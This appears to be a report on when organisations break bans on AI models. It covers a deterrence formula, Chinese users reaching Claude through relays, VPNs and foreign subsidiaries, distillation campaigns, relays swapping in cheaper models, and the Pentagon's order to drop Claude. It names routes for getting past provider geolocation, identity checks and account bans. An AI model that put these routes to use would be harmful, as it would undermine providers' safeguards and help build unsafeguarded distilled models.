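# How large an advantage makes organisations break bans on AI models

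## When breaking a ban pays, and how the gap between models is measured

A ban on an AI model forbids some people or organisations to use a given model, or any model from a given developer. The models are mostly large language models, programs that write text and computer code on request and can now carry out long tasks with little supervision. Three American companies sell the strongest ones: Anthropic (whose models are called Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and Google (Gemini). Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot (Kimi), Z.ai (GLM) and MiniMax, sell models that score lower and have usually cost less. They publish many of these as open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Some bans stop Chinese companies from using American models, some stop Americans from using Chinese ones, and some apply only to one employer's staff.

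Organisations sometimes break bans, but no known study has directly measured how much better or cheaper a forbidden AI model must be before they do. Blocked websites, unlicensed software, smuggled chips and trade sanctions offer comparisons. Any answer has to start from what the user loses by obeying, which depends on the best permitted substitute, the most useful model the user may lawfully use instead. The capability gap is how much better the forbidden model does the user's work than this substitute, and the price gap is how much cheaper it is for the same work.

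The advantage of a banned model depends heavily on which substitutes are still allowed. The company Artificial Analysis runs many tests on each model and combines the results into one score. On December 8, 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led its index with 65 points, while GPT-6.2 Astra had 62 and the best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, had 47, according to *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu. An employee whose company bans only Claude loses three points by switching to GPT-6.2 Astra, while a Chinese company that avoids all three American providers loses eighteen.

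### Who bans, and what counts as evasion

The risk a user takes in breaking a ban depends on who imposes it. A provider can refuse customers, as Anthropic does with companies under Chinese control, but it enforces the ban mainly by closing accounts, and an offender can often open another. An employer that forbids a tool can dismiss staff who use it, and it sees more than a provider does because it owns the laptops and the network.

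Governments can ban models as buyers or as regulators. As a buyer, a government can keep a model out of its own offices, as the Pentagon did when it told staff to stop using Claude. It can also write the ban into its contracts, so that a supplier who disobeys may lose its largest customer. As a regulator, it can stop a service across the whole country, as Italy's privacy authority did with ChatGPT for about a month in 2023, and enforce the order with fines.

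Evasion here means use that breaks a ban in force. Lawful workarounds and slow compliance can look the same from outside. For example, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's office for testing AI models, ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights on its own cloud servers and never sent a query to Z.ai. A firm barred from sending data to Chinese AI services could lawfully do the same, but not if the rule barred Chinese models themselves. Similarly, if an order gives offices six months to remove a tool, an office that still runs it in the fifth month is complying. Counting such cases as evasion would overstate how many organisations evade bans and understate how large an advantage it takes to tempt them.

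### The break-even gap

The economic theory of deterrence goes back to Gary Becker (1968), who in *Crime and Punishment* treated an offence as a gamble. Suppose the offence leaves the offender with income Y, the chance of conviction is p, and the punishment is worth f in money. The offender's expected utility is then

> p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where U is the satisfaction that a sum of money brings. The offender goes ahead if this exceeds what honest conduct would bring. On this view lawbreakers need no special taste for crime; their gains and risks simply differ from other people's.

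In *Income Tax Evasion* (1972), Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo applied the idea to a taxpayer who decides how much income to hide. In their basic model, hiding at least a little pays whenever the chance of detection times the penalty rate is below the tax rate. If the tax is 30%, and the taxpayer pays a 60% penalty instead of the tax on any hidden income the inspector finds, hiding some income pays when the chance of detection is below one half. They then added loss of reputation, which the taxpayer may suffer on top of the penalty. Companies also choose how far to break a ban on an AI model, since they can use it on one project or on all of them. Some also have reasons other than the penalty to comply, and will not break a rule even when they are sure to get away with it.

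For an organisation that compares a forbidden model with its best permitted substitute, the theory comes down to one line. Evasion pays when

> V × g > F + p × L + R

V is the yearly value of the work that the model touches, and g is the gap as a share of that value. F is friction, meaning the time, trouble and loss of quality or security that evasion brings even if nobody notices. p is the chance of detection and L is the loss that follows, so p × L is the expected penalty. R is the organisation's reluctance to break rules, expressed in money. Dividing the right-hand side by V gives the break-even gap, at which the gain from the forbidden model equals the full cost of evading.

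The numbers in this example are invented. A firm spends $20 million a year on software developers, whose output is worth what they cost. Evasion costs $100,000 a year in friction, the chance of detection is 10%, and the loss on detection is $3 million. The firm has no scruples, so R is zero. The expected penalty is $300,000 and the full cost is $400,000, so the break-even gap is 2% of output. If the chance of detection rises to 50%, the expected penalty rises to $1.5 million, the full cost to $1.6 million and the break-even gap to 8%.

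Even 8% is not much. If a banned model made this firm's developers 10% more productive, the firm could expect to profit from using it despite a 50% chance of being caught.

The result depends heavily on V. With the costs of the 10% case, a firm that spends $1 million on developers breaks even at 40% and one that spends $200 million breaks even at 0.2%. In practice, a large firm would face higher costs because it has more to lose and more employees who might talk, so the real difference between small and large firms is probably smaller. But much of the work of evading a ban (finding a supplier, setting up payment, hiding the traffic) does not grow in proportion to the number of developers, which gives large firms an edge.

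A firm cannot save more by switching models than it now spends on them. If the firm in the example pays $300,000 a year for permitted models, even a free forbidden model would not cover the $400,000 cost of evasion. The gain from a more capable model is not limited by that spending, because it applies to the whole $20 million. So unless models are a large part of the firm's costs, a model that is many times cheaper can be worth less to it than one that is modestly better.

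The example also treats a risky loss as equal to its average, which Becker did not do. A 10% chance of losing $3 million and a 1% chance of losing $30 million have the same average loss, but a cautious firm fears the second more. A firm worth only $5 million has little reason to, because it cannot lose more than it has. The people making the decision may also stand to gain or lose differently from the organisation. A manager who fears prosecution may obey a ban that the company would gain from breaking, and an engineer who wants to finish early may break one at the company's expense.

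### Why behaviour gives only bounds

Every term in the formula varies between organisations, so the break-even gap is a distribution rather than a single threshold. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 5% of organisations would evade a ban for a gain of 1%, 30% for a gain of 10% and 60% for a gain of 40%. A regulator would want to know how many more organisations start to evade as the gap widens. In this example, widening it from 1% to 10% leads a further 25% of all organisations to evade.

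Nobody can observe a threshold directly. An organisation that evades a ban when the gap is 10% has a threshold of 10% or lower, possibly far lower. If it complies at that gap, its threshold is above 10%, and perhaps no realistic gap would make it evade. Counting evaders at a single moment therefore gives one point on the distribution of thresholds. If 30% of organisations evade at a gap of 10%, then 30% of thresholds are at or below 10%. Estimating one organisation's threshold more exactly requires seeing it comply at one gap and evade at another. A firm that complied at 4% and evaded at 10%, while enforcement stayed the same, has a threshold between the two.

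Real evidence is rarely that clear. Firms that successfully evade a ban stay hidden, so any count of them is probably too low, and the uncounted ones are mistaken for compliant firms. Firms also respond to the gap they believe exists, which may be out of date. A company that set up foreign accounts when the gap was wide has already overcome much of the friction, so it may carry on after the gap has become too small to have made it start. Its present behaviour therefore puts an upper bound on the gap needed to keep it breaking the ban, but the gap needed to make it start may be larger.

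### When a firm declines the stronger system

So far a larger gap has always made evasion more attractive. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, describes conditions under which a firm does better to use less of a stronger AI system, with no ban involved. In the model, the firm chooses how widely to deploy AI (α) and how much to spend on security (d). Its profit is

> (θ + μ)α − α²/2 − [α / (α + d)] × λαθ − d

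where θ is the capability of the system, μ is how well the firm has prepared its processes for AI, and λ is how severe a security breach would be. The first two terms are the gain from deployment less the mounting cost of reorganising work around it. The long term is the expected loss from a breach. The chance of a breach, α / (α + d), rises with deployment and falls with security spending. The damage rises with capability, because Choi assumes that firms with weak internal controls give stronger systems more data and more authority to act.

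If a firm sets its security spending at the best level, its optimal deployment is θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ), provided that λθ is at least 1 and the result is not negative. Deployment falls as capability θ rises, while θ is smaller than λ. With λ = 4 and μ = 4, raising capability from 1 to 4 cuts deployment from 2 to 1, and deployment returns to 2 only when capability reaches 9. A less prepared firm, with μ = 2, deploys 1.25 at a capability of 0.25 but nothing at any capability from 1 to 9.

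The result depends on the assumption about authority. Choi points out that the effect weakens or disappears if the firm limits what the system can reach regardless of how capable it is. The analysis is also purely theoretical. Choi cites surveys in which many firms give AI agents more access than the agents need, but does not estimate λ for anyone. Still, the assumption fits forbidden models rather well. Blocked users often go through a relay, a server abroad that passes requests on to the AI provider. The relay's operator can read everything in those requests, and so sees more when a firm trusts the model with more.

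This complicates the logic of bounds, because a bank that stays off a forbidden model may fear the penalty, or it may not want the model on any terms it can get. In the second case, friction grows with the gap, and a somewhat better model could leave the bank less willing to evade the ban than before. Anyone who attributed this restraint to the ban would overestimate the effect of enforcement.

### Why the measures of a gap convert badly

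The break-even formula needs the gap between models as a share of the value of the user's work, but published comparisons rarely state it that way. Most report points on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks, and the choice of tasks can make the gap negligible or large. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compares that Chinese model with two American ones, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4%, Opus 4.8 90.9% and GPT-5.5 95.5%. On PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a command-line tool in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, Opus 4.8 60.7% and GPT-5.5 78.0%. A user who obeyed a ban on the American models would therefore lose almost nothing on science questions but a lot on porting software.

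Even when everyone agrees on the tasks, scores can mislead, because the same lead can help one user a great deal and another hardly at all. CAISI combines its benchmarks into a scale on which a model that is 400 points ahead has ten times the odds of solving a task. If the weaker model solves a task 50% of the time, a 400-point lead raises the success rate to about 91%. On an easier task, which the weaker model already solves 95% of the time, the same lead raises the rate only to about 99.5%.

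Percentages are also flawed because the zero of the scale may be arbitrary. Fudan University's summary of the 2026 AI Index Report puts Claude Opus 4.6 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese model on Arena in March 2026. Arena asks people to vote between two models' answers and rates the models as chess federations rate players. The top scores are near 1,500, so a 2.7% lead is about 40 points, which means that voters prefer the better model about 56% of the time. A firm can't calculate from the 2.7% or the 56% how much more work it would get done with the better model.

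"Months behind" is easier to grasp. It measures how long a user would have to wait for the permitted model to match today's banned one. But how much a month matters depends on how fast the leading models are improving. Between late October and early December 2026, the top American score on the Artificial Analysis index rose by seven points and the top Chinese score by one, by Huxiu's count. A user loses more by being six months behind in a period like that than when progress is slow. Time horizons, another proposed measure, express a model's ability as the length of the tasks it can complete, in hours of human work. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, favours them partly because they are "economically interpretable". An hour of a developer's time has a price, so time horizons are closer to what the formula requires, but the user must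 still know how many of its own tasks fall between the two models' horizons.

Developers quote prices in dollars per million tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026) lists GLM-5.2 at $1.40 per million tokens of input and $4.40 per million of output. Models use very different numbers of tokens on the same task, so price per task is a better measure, but it depends on which tasks are in the test. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1 vs GLM-5.2* reports that GLM-5.2 at its highest setting cost $0.32 a task on the index in July 2026 and $0.96 on a later version. A model's price and score also vary with its effort setting. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured Claude Opus 5.5 at 35 points for $0.98 a task on low effort, and at 58 points for $10.04 on maximum.

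The cost of a finished task includes the cost of failed attempts. On FrontierCode 2.0, a test that grades AI-written code on whether a project's maintainer would accept it, Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded 46% of the time and the best open-weight model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 28%. If, for illustration, an attempt costs $10 with Claude and $0.50 with DeepSeek, a success costs about $22 with Claude and $1.80 with DeepSeek, a twelvefold difference. If each attempt also takes $30 of a developer's time to check, a success costs $87 with Claude and $109 with DeepSeek, which makes DeepSeek about a quarter more expensive.

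### The gap between American and Chinese models in late 2026

During 2026, observers described the American lead over China as negligible, as half a year and as large, sometimes within the same month. The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reported an estimate by Bloomberg Intelligence, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a smaller estimate in October. CAISI measured the gap in months instead.

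| Date in 2026 | Comparison | American lead | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier | about 8 months | CAISI |
| June | Chinese and American models on top benchmarks | 6%, down from 9% in May | The Next Web |
| July | GLM-5.2 (June 2026), level with GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | about 6 months | CAISI |
| October 9 | Top Chinese and American models | around 3% | China Daily |
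| October 27 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 | 12 points | Artificial Analysis |
| December 8 | MiniMax-M4 and Claude Fable 5.2 | 18 points | Huxiu |

The jump in October came largely from a change of test. On October 27 Artificial Analysis replaced its mix of benchmarks with one that gives more weight to long tasks in coding and scientific research. Private questions or answers make up 60% of the new mix, so developers cannot easily train for them. The best open-weight model trailed the leader by 3 points under the old mix and by 12 under the new one. The gap on the new test then widened to 18 points because the American companies released new models in November.

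Measured in months, the lead has been much steadier. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into a Capabilities Index, found that since 2023 Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average, with a range of four to fourteen. A November reply on *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (2026), a discussion page on the forum LessWrong, reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on October 23, scored 162 on the same index, a level that GPT-5.5 Pro had first exceeded exactly six months earlier, on April 23. Half a year or a little more is probably the best single description of the lead before the November releases. The percentages from the summer and early autumn understated the lead on demanding work.

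An average also doesn't show how large the gap is for particular users. On the October tests, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, which was the highest score of any model. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests scientific research, it scored 34% against 63% for GPT-6 Astra. Kimi's weights were not yet public. Among models that anyone could download, the best scored 32 on the index, 26 points behind the leader and below Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku 5.5.

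Evasion also partly determines the size of the gap. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) divides Chinese capabilities into what China produces itself and what it gets from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage and, above all, distillation, which means training one model on another's output. If the paper is right about how much distillation contributes, forbidden use of American models helps to close the gap that makes such use attractive.

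Within a year, the price advantage moved from Chinese to American models, at least among the stronger ones. According to the translation in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), a 2026 report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put Chinese models at up to 17 times cheaper than comparable American ones on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Kimi K3 within three points of Claude Fable 5, at $0.94 a task against $2.75. But OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored within one point of Claude Fable 5 at $1.04, so most of the saving was already available from an American company. By December, GLM-5.4 cost $5.08 a task and scored 42, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol cost $1.01 and scored 57, so a firm under a ban on Chinese models would have had no reason to break it for GLM-5.4.

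A chart that Simon Willison, a software developer, reproduced on his weblog shows DeepSeek V4 Flash costing roughly $0.028 a task, while every model that beat it cost between $0.40 and $3, or 14 to 107 times as much. V4 Flash scored 50 on the index used at the time. The later V4.1 Flash scored only 32 on the harder October mix, so cheap models save money mainly on bulk work that a weaker model can already do and that needs little checking.

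## Chinese companies that use Claude despite Anthropic's ban

Anthropic itself imposes the ban on using Claude in China. Qian (2026) observes in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* that the Chinese government has no great wish to keep its developers away from American models. People who break the ban therefore risk little more than a closed account, and many do break it. In *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions*, academics and engineers at several technology companies in China told WIRED's reporters that they preferred Claude to Chinese models for writing code.

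### How the ban tightened

Anthropic leaves China off its list of supported countries. To open an account, a customer needs a phone number, an overseas credit card and a billing address that matches the card. Chinese-owned companies could still buy access through subsidiaries abroad until September 5, 2025, when Anthropic extended the ban to entities anywhere in the world that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions.

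In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some users for a government photo ID and a live selfie. According to Qian, it was the first big consumer AI service to check identity this closely, though only certain uses or warning signs trigger the check. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had also contained hidden code that could flag users in China or with links to a Chinese lab, according to The Decoder's *Claude Code's complicated China problem*. Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic called the code an experiment from March against account abuse and distillation, and said stronger safeguards had since replaced it.

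The co-founder of a Beijing startup told The Information that he lost access to Claude Code shortly after Anthropic announced the identity checks, though he did not know whether the checks were the cause. That weekend he switched to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI also bars customers in China, but it did not ask for identity documents.

So he switched from one forbidden model to another, rather than to the Chinese models he could lawfully have used. This is one man's decision over one weekend, but it gives a rough idea of how large an advantage makes someone break a ban. For him, Claude's lead over Codex did not justify the trouble of getting back into Claude, but Codex's lead over the Chinese tools did justify the smaller trouble of using Codex. His switch also shows that a stricter ban by one American company can send users to another American company, which an observer who watched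 only Claude would mistake for compliance.

### Ant, ByteDance and the sources behind the reports

The Information's article on the identity checks, by Juro Osawa, attributed Anthropic's popularity in China to businesses, including big technology companies, that got round its restrictions. The Financial Times named two of these companies in July. According to OODA Loop's *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude*, which summarises the newspaper's report, people familiar with the matter said that the payments company Ant Group gave its employees corporate Claude accounts. Employees reached these through an intranet connected to an Ant entity in Singapore. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, began in 2026 to let engineers claim personal Claude subscriptions as expenses, but did not arrange access itself. The engineers connected through virtual private networks (VPNs),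 which make a user appear to be in another country. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* lists Microsoft's Azure cloud among the other routes Chinese firms used.

Many articles carried the story, including *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (Chang, 2026) and *Anthropic closes loopholes allowing Chinese access to Claude AI* (The News International, 2026), but they all drew on the same Financial Times report, so they don't independently confirm it. The claim about ByteDance seems better supported than the one about Ant, because it came from five employees, who would know whether the company had paid their expenses. The sources for Ant were unnamed people whose positions were not given. Nobody has published how many staff at either company used Claude, or what the companies paid.

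Ant and ByteDance spread the risk differently. Ant held the accounts itself, so if Anthropic closed them, everyone who relied on them would lose access at once. At ByteDance, each engineer opened an account and personally broke Anthropic's terms, while the company only paid the bill, so losing one account would hardly affect it. This report still counts ByteDance as an evader because it knowingly paid for use that the ban forbids, but it may have done so because its engineers wanted Claude, rather than because management had weighed the advantage against the risk.

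ByteDance's case is especially informative because the company develops its own AI models. Its engineers are permitted to use those models at little or no extra cost, yet the company paid a competitor for a product they preferred.

### Who buys from relays

Individuals, and companies with no convenient foreign office, can buy from the relays, which people in China call transfer stations. Customers send their requests to a relay and pay it in yuan through WeChat or Alipay. Qian describes a chain of businesses, most of which know only the businesses they deal with directly. Merchants supply accounts to the relays, the relays forward requests and spread them over many accounts, and resellers buy access wholesale and sell it through shopping sites such as Taobao. When Anthropic closes a relay's accounts, the merchants and customers remain, and a replacement relay can open within hours.

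The customers include students, professors, hobbyists, individual developers, and businesses that route internal work through a relay or build Claude into their own products. Public lists rank the better-known relays by price and uptime. In one office building in Beijing's Haidian district, six of about 30 tenants sold access to Claude, according to an occupant quoted in The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*. By October, IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic's Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026) had cited a report that the trade had expanded rapidly.

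Relays break Chinese rules as well as Anthropic's, because the government requires AI services to register and pass a security assessment. Qian found that most small relays skip these steps without being punished, and that the risk of punishment rises with size. This probably helps explain why the trade consists of many small sellers, few of which have a reputation to protect.

### How many relays there are

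The security firm Team Cymru produced the only large count of relay servers. Markovic (2026), in *80,000 relay servers help users in China*, reports that the firm's researchers confirmed 10,867 relays from eight days of internet scanning data, and that their total later passed 80,000. The first 10,867 were on 457 networks, and no hosting company had more than about 11% of them, so no single company could shut down much of the trade.

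The count may be too low. All but 58 of those 10,867 relays ran one of two related open-source programs. But *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found 17 relays in the code behind academic papers, and 11 of them ran on a different family of software. Either the market changed between that study, in late 2025, and Team Cymru's count the following summer, or Team Cymru's method misses one kind of relay.

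The total of 80,000 may also be too high as a measure of evasion. Cimpanu (2026) points out in *Network of 10,000 AI servers masks Chinese malicious activity* that companies use similar software lawfully, to store repeated queries and save money. Cimpanu reports that Team Cymru analysed the traffic of a sample of 100 servers, which came mostly from China and went to Western AI services. Some groups of servers appeared to be for getting round regional bans, while others appeared to be for distillation. The total may also include relays that had closed by the time others opened.

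The number of users also can't be worked out from the number of servers alone. Team Cymru saw connections from more than 4,000 internet addresses in China and Hong Kong to one group of 304 relays on American servers, or about 13 addresses per relay. At that rate, 80,000 relays would serve about a million addresses. But the group may not be typical, and one address can belong to a single programmer, an office of two hundred people or another reseller.

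The researchers could not read the prompts or answers, so they guessed the purpose from the volume of data. Seventeen relays in the group sent traffic directly to Anthropic and uploaded 58 times as much data as they downloaded. Markovic reports that this upload volume could fit large-scale automated querying. It could also fit ordinary programming, since a coding agent often sends long files with a request and gets back a few changed lines.

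### A forbidden product at a discount

Claude costs less through relays in China than it does from Anthropic, although smuggled goods usually cost more than the same goods in a shop because the smuggler wants payment for the risk. Relays usually charge one yuan (about 14 cents) for tokens that Anthropic sells for a dollar, and Qian gives the general range as 70–90% below the official price.

Some of the discount comes from Anthropic's pricing. Heavy users of a flat-rate subscription pay far less per token than customers who pay by volume, so a relay can share one subscription among several people and undercut the official volume price. Relays also resell allowances that other customers have not used, and exploit free credits and discounts meant for students or companies. Some accounts are paid for with stolen credit cards and cost the relay almost nothing, though Qian could not establish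 how many. Relays can also fund the discount by answering with a cheaper model than the one the customer chose, or by keeping customers' conversations and selling them.

Several Chinese developers said publicly that relays make their real profit from selling these records and offer cheap access merely to attract customers. Qian could not verify that relays sell them systematically. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) later supported the developers' account, stating that Chinese labs buy transcripts from resellers, including relay operators. It is unknown how much of the discount these sales pay for.

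Because of the discount, use of a relay is poor evidence of how large a capability gap it takes to make someone break a ban. The condition for evasion needs another term:

> V × g + S > F + p × L + R

S is the money saved on the model itself, meaning the bill for the permitted model minus the bill for the forbidden one. If the forbidden model costs more, S is negative.

In another example with invented numbers, a firm's developers cost $1 million a year, and it pays $50,000 for Chinese models. The same use of Claude would cost $100,000 at official prices or $20,000 through a relay. Friction and the expected penalty add $40,000, and the firm has no scruples about breaking the ban. Through the relay, it saves $30,000 on fees, which leaves a net cost of $10,000, so it breaks even if Claude improves its developers' output by just 1% over the Chinese models. At the official price, it pays $50,000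 more in fees, for a net cost of $90,000, and needs a 9% improvement. An observer who saw the firm using Claude and knew everything except the price it paid could not tell whether a 1% improvement would have been enough.

At the prices per task that Artificial Analysis measured in July, any discount above about 66% makes Claude Fable 5 cheaper than Kimi K3, and every discount in Qian's range is larger than that. This suggests that a customer of such a relay would want to switch from Kimi K3 to Claude even if the two models were equally good.

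The true saving is smaller than relays advertise. The provider stores material that the model has recently read and charges very little to reuse it from the same account. Relays that move customers between accounts lose this discount, so customers pay the full rate again. Some relays may also overstate the number of tokens used.

A few cases come closer to showing demand for capability alone. Ant's corporate accounts and ByteDance's reimbursed subscriptions probably cost close to the normal price, since neither company needed a relay. Some relays also sell without a discount. Zhang and colleagues found one that charged the official rate for OpenAI's GPT-5 and another that charged 9% more than the official rate for GPT-4o-mini. Customers of these relays paid for access, or for the convenience of paying in yuan. Convenience does matter to some customers, because all three relays they tested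 also sold DeepSeek's models, which anyone in China can lawfully buy from DeepSeek.

### What the customers received

Zhang and colleagues, mostly at the CISPA research centre in Germany, identified 17 relays and compared three of them with the official services, testing eight models on each. Qian cites their audit as evidence of widespread swapping of models, but mistakenly describes it as a test of all 17 relays. The models came from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, so the audit contains no direct evidence about Claude.

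On MedQA, a set of questions from the American medical licensing examination, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% correctly through Google's own service and about 37% through the relays. The relays probably had not swapped in a different model, because a fingerprinting method that compares a model's answers to chosen questions with those of known models identified Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three. The researchers suspect that the relays ran the real model with its reasoning switched off or cut short to save money. Even if customers did get the real model, a permitted Chinese one would almost certainly have scored higher than 37%.

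Other results do point to swapping. Of the 24 combinations of relay and model, 11 failed the fingerprint test. One relay's "GPT-4o-mini" looked like Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight Chinese model, and "GPT-5" at two relays looked like GLM-4-9B, another small one. The test was right 96% of the time on services whose models the researchers knew.

Even so, the fingerprint match between the two suspect versions of GPT-5 and GLM-4-9B is hard to accept as it stands. On AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, the suspect versions scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5. Qwen2.5-7B, which is about the size of GLM-4-9B, solved 3% of the problems. The relays may have sent only some requests to a small model, or the fingerprint may have matched the wrong model.

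On the mathematics and science tests, average accuracy fell by less than 3 points at the best of the three relays and by almost 10 at the worst, but on medical and legal questions all three lost about 15 points or more. Price did not predict how much accuracy fell, although 24 observations are too few to rule out a moderate link. Customers could not easily complain, because individuals who gave no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 relays, and four relays had closed by the time the researchers finished writing.

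If half of a customer's requests go to a model no better than the permitted one, the customer gets half the advantage measured by benchmarks. Published capability gaps therefore overstate what relay users gain. Many users may not know this, since poor answers show up mainly on difficult tasks.

### Firms and individuals

A student may reasonably accept the risk that a stranger reads some homework in exchange for an 80% discount, but a company that sends its source code and customer data through the same relay exposes much more. Qian reports that some developers worry about fraud and blackmail, and that some have built their own relays so that nobody else handles their data. Ant also avoided this problem by going through its own Singapore entity.

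The discount therefore probably explains more of the evasion by individuals and very small businesses than by large companies. Large companies have reason to pay more for a route they control, so their behaviour is better evidence of what capability is worth. This distinction is not strict, because Qian also found businesses among the relays' customers.

Neither group seems to have strong scruples. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told WIRED that Chinese policymakers and engineers are much less bothered than Americans about using a rival country's products. This makes R small in the formula.

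### Copying Claude to train other models

Some of the heaviest users want Claude's answers mainly as training data. Anthropic first disclosed campaigns to collect them in February 2026, when it reported over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (quoted by Commsrisk). By September it had attributed further campaigns to seven Chinese labs. The largest came from operators affiliated with Alibaba, which has forbidden its own staff to use Claude Code. Anthropic observed more than 151 million exchanges from these operators between May and July, over nine times the total it reported in February. Some of the increase may reflect better detection.

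The Alibaba campaign made Claude write out its reasoning before each answer and turned the results into training examples for Alibaba's Qwen models. It peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. After Anthropic banned a first pool of almost 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

A lab that does this keeps what its own model has learned and can sell the improvement to all its customers, whereas an ordinary firm benefits from Claude only while it has access. The lab may therefore have good reason to break the ban even if its engineers would be content to use a Chinese model for their daily work. Its break-even gap could be far smaller than that of a bank or a game studio, so its behaviour is weak evidence of how they would behave.

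It is hard to tell from outside whether a company is using Claude for ordinary work, such as programming, or to collect training data. Alibaba's operators also had Claude help build the systems in which Alibaba trains its models, which is closer to ordinary programming. Some accounts in the operators' second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. A relay's ordinary customers can also supply training data without knowing it, if the relay's operator sells their conversations.

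According to Anthropic, the lab Moonshot used Claude to answer some requests for its own Kimi model, so users who had chosen a permitted model received a banned one. Moonshot also kept the exchanges for training. Some relays probably do the reverse and give customers who ask for Claude a Chinese model. Both practices make it harder to count who uses which model, and Moonshot's may have made Kimi look better to its users than it was.

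### Anthropic's case and the objections to it

Anthropic prohibits using Claude in China or helping anyone get access to it there, as the company stressed in now Finance's *AI丨Anthropic據報加大力道封堵 防中企繞道用Claude* (2026). Its spokesperson Michael Aciman told WIRED that it uses evolving detection systems, including identity checks, and works to disrupt the networks that resell access. Much of Anthropic's argument concerns distillation, in which another model is trained on Claude's outputs. Anthropic says that distillation campaigns depend on fraud, and that their use of stolen cards and credentials harms legitimate customers. It also argues that the resulting model acquires Claude's abilities without Claude's safeguards. In Anthropic's own research, a distilled model could gain dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the copied exchanges contained little about those subjects.

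Qian argues that most people involved with relays simply want a better or cheaper assistant, and that Anthropic and the White House, which issued a memo on distillation in April 2026, are wrong to describe relays as a tool of a few Chinese labs. In Qian's view, each new control has created a business that defeats it, and some of those businesses buy identities from poor people in other countries. Relays also weaken safety monitoring, because Anthropic sees the relay and not the person using it. Dangerous requests are therefore harder to trace, and closing the account does not stop the person who sent them.

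The prices support part of this criticism. If the identity checks had made accounts scarce, relays should have become expensive, but Qian found them selling access at a fraction of the official price after the checks began. However, prices could stay low even if genuine access were hard to get, because relays can pay with stolen cards, sell users' conversations and substitute another model for Claude.

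Qian's broader claim, that blocking rarely stops determined users, is harder to test because a relay's customers do not include people who gave up. The Beijing founder left Claude, at least for a time. The ban may fail to stop the people who want Claude most but still keep out many who want it a little less.

### Advantage, cost, penalty and share

For most of 2026, the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by around half a year. Qian told WIRED that the gap was six to nine months and that developers could plainly feel it when coding. Nobody has measured how much more work a Chinese firm gets done with Claude. Relay customers also got a discount of 70–90%, while Ant and ByteDance probably got little or none.

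No reliable estimate exists of how much evading the ban costs. The main drawbacks for relay customers are that they get worse answers than they paid for, their data is exposed, and relays occasionally disappear. Large companies need either a foreign entity or a stock of personal accounts, and many already have a foreign entity.

The penalty is small. Anthropic closes accounts, and users in China often report losing theirs without warning, but the chance of a closure in a given month is unknown. The user loses the account and some working time. A relay's customer may lose only a few hours, because the closed account belongs to somebody else. No Chinese company is known to have paid a fine or damages for using Claude.

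The share of Chinese companies that evade the ban is also unknown. The closest estimate comes from academic research. Zhang and colleagues began their search with papers from two leading AI conferences of 2024 and found 92 projects whose code called a commercial language model. Of these, 21 (23%) used at least one relay. The share among researchers who faced a ban was probably well above 23%, because the 92 include projects from countries where access was lawful, while most of the authors whom the wider search linked to relays worked in places such as China. This rate may not apply to companies, since researchers usually publish their results and have less to fear from a relay operator reading them first.

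## Staff ordered to give up Claude at the Pentagon and Alibaba

Employers can punish users more heavily than Anthropic can. In 2026, the US Department of Defense and the Chinese technology group Alibaba both ordered staff to stop using Claude. Pentagon staff complained to reporters and some delayed giving it up, but nearly everything they described was lawful at the time.

### The dispute and the order

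In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) traces the dispute to reports that the military used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic reportedly asked about that use, and officials began to worry that the company might try to restrict them. They asked AI companies to let the military use their models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic was willing to adapt its policies but refused to allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were too unreliable for such weapons.

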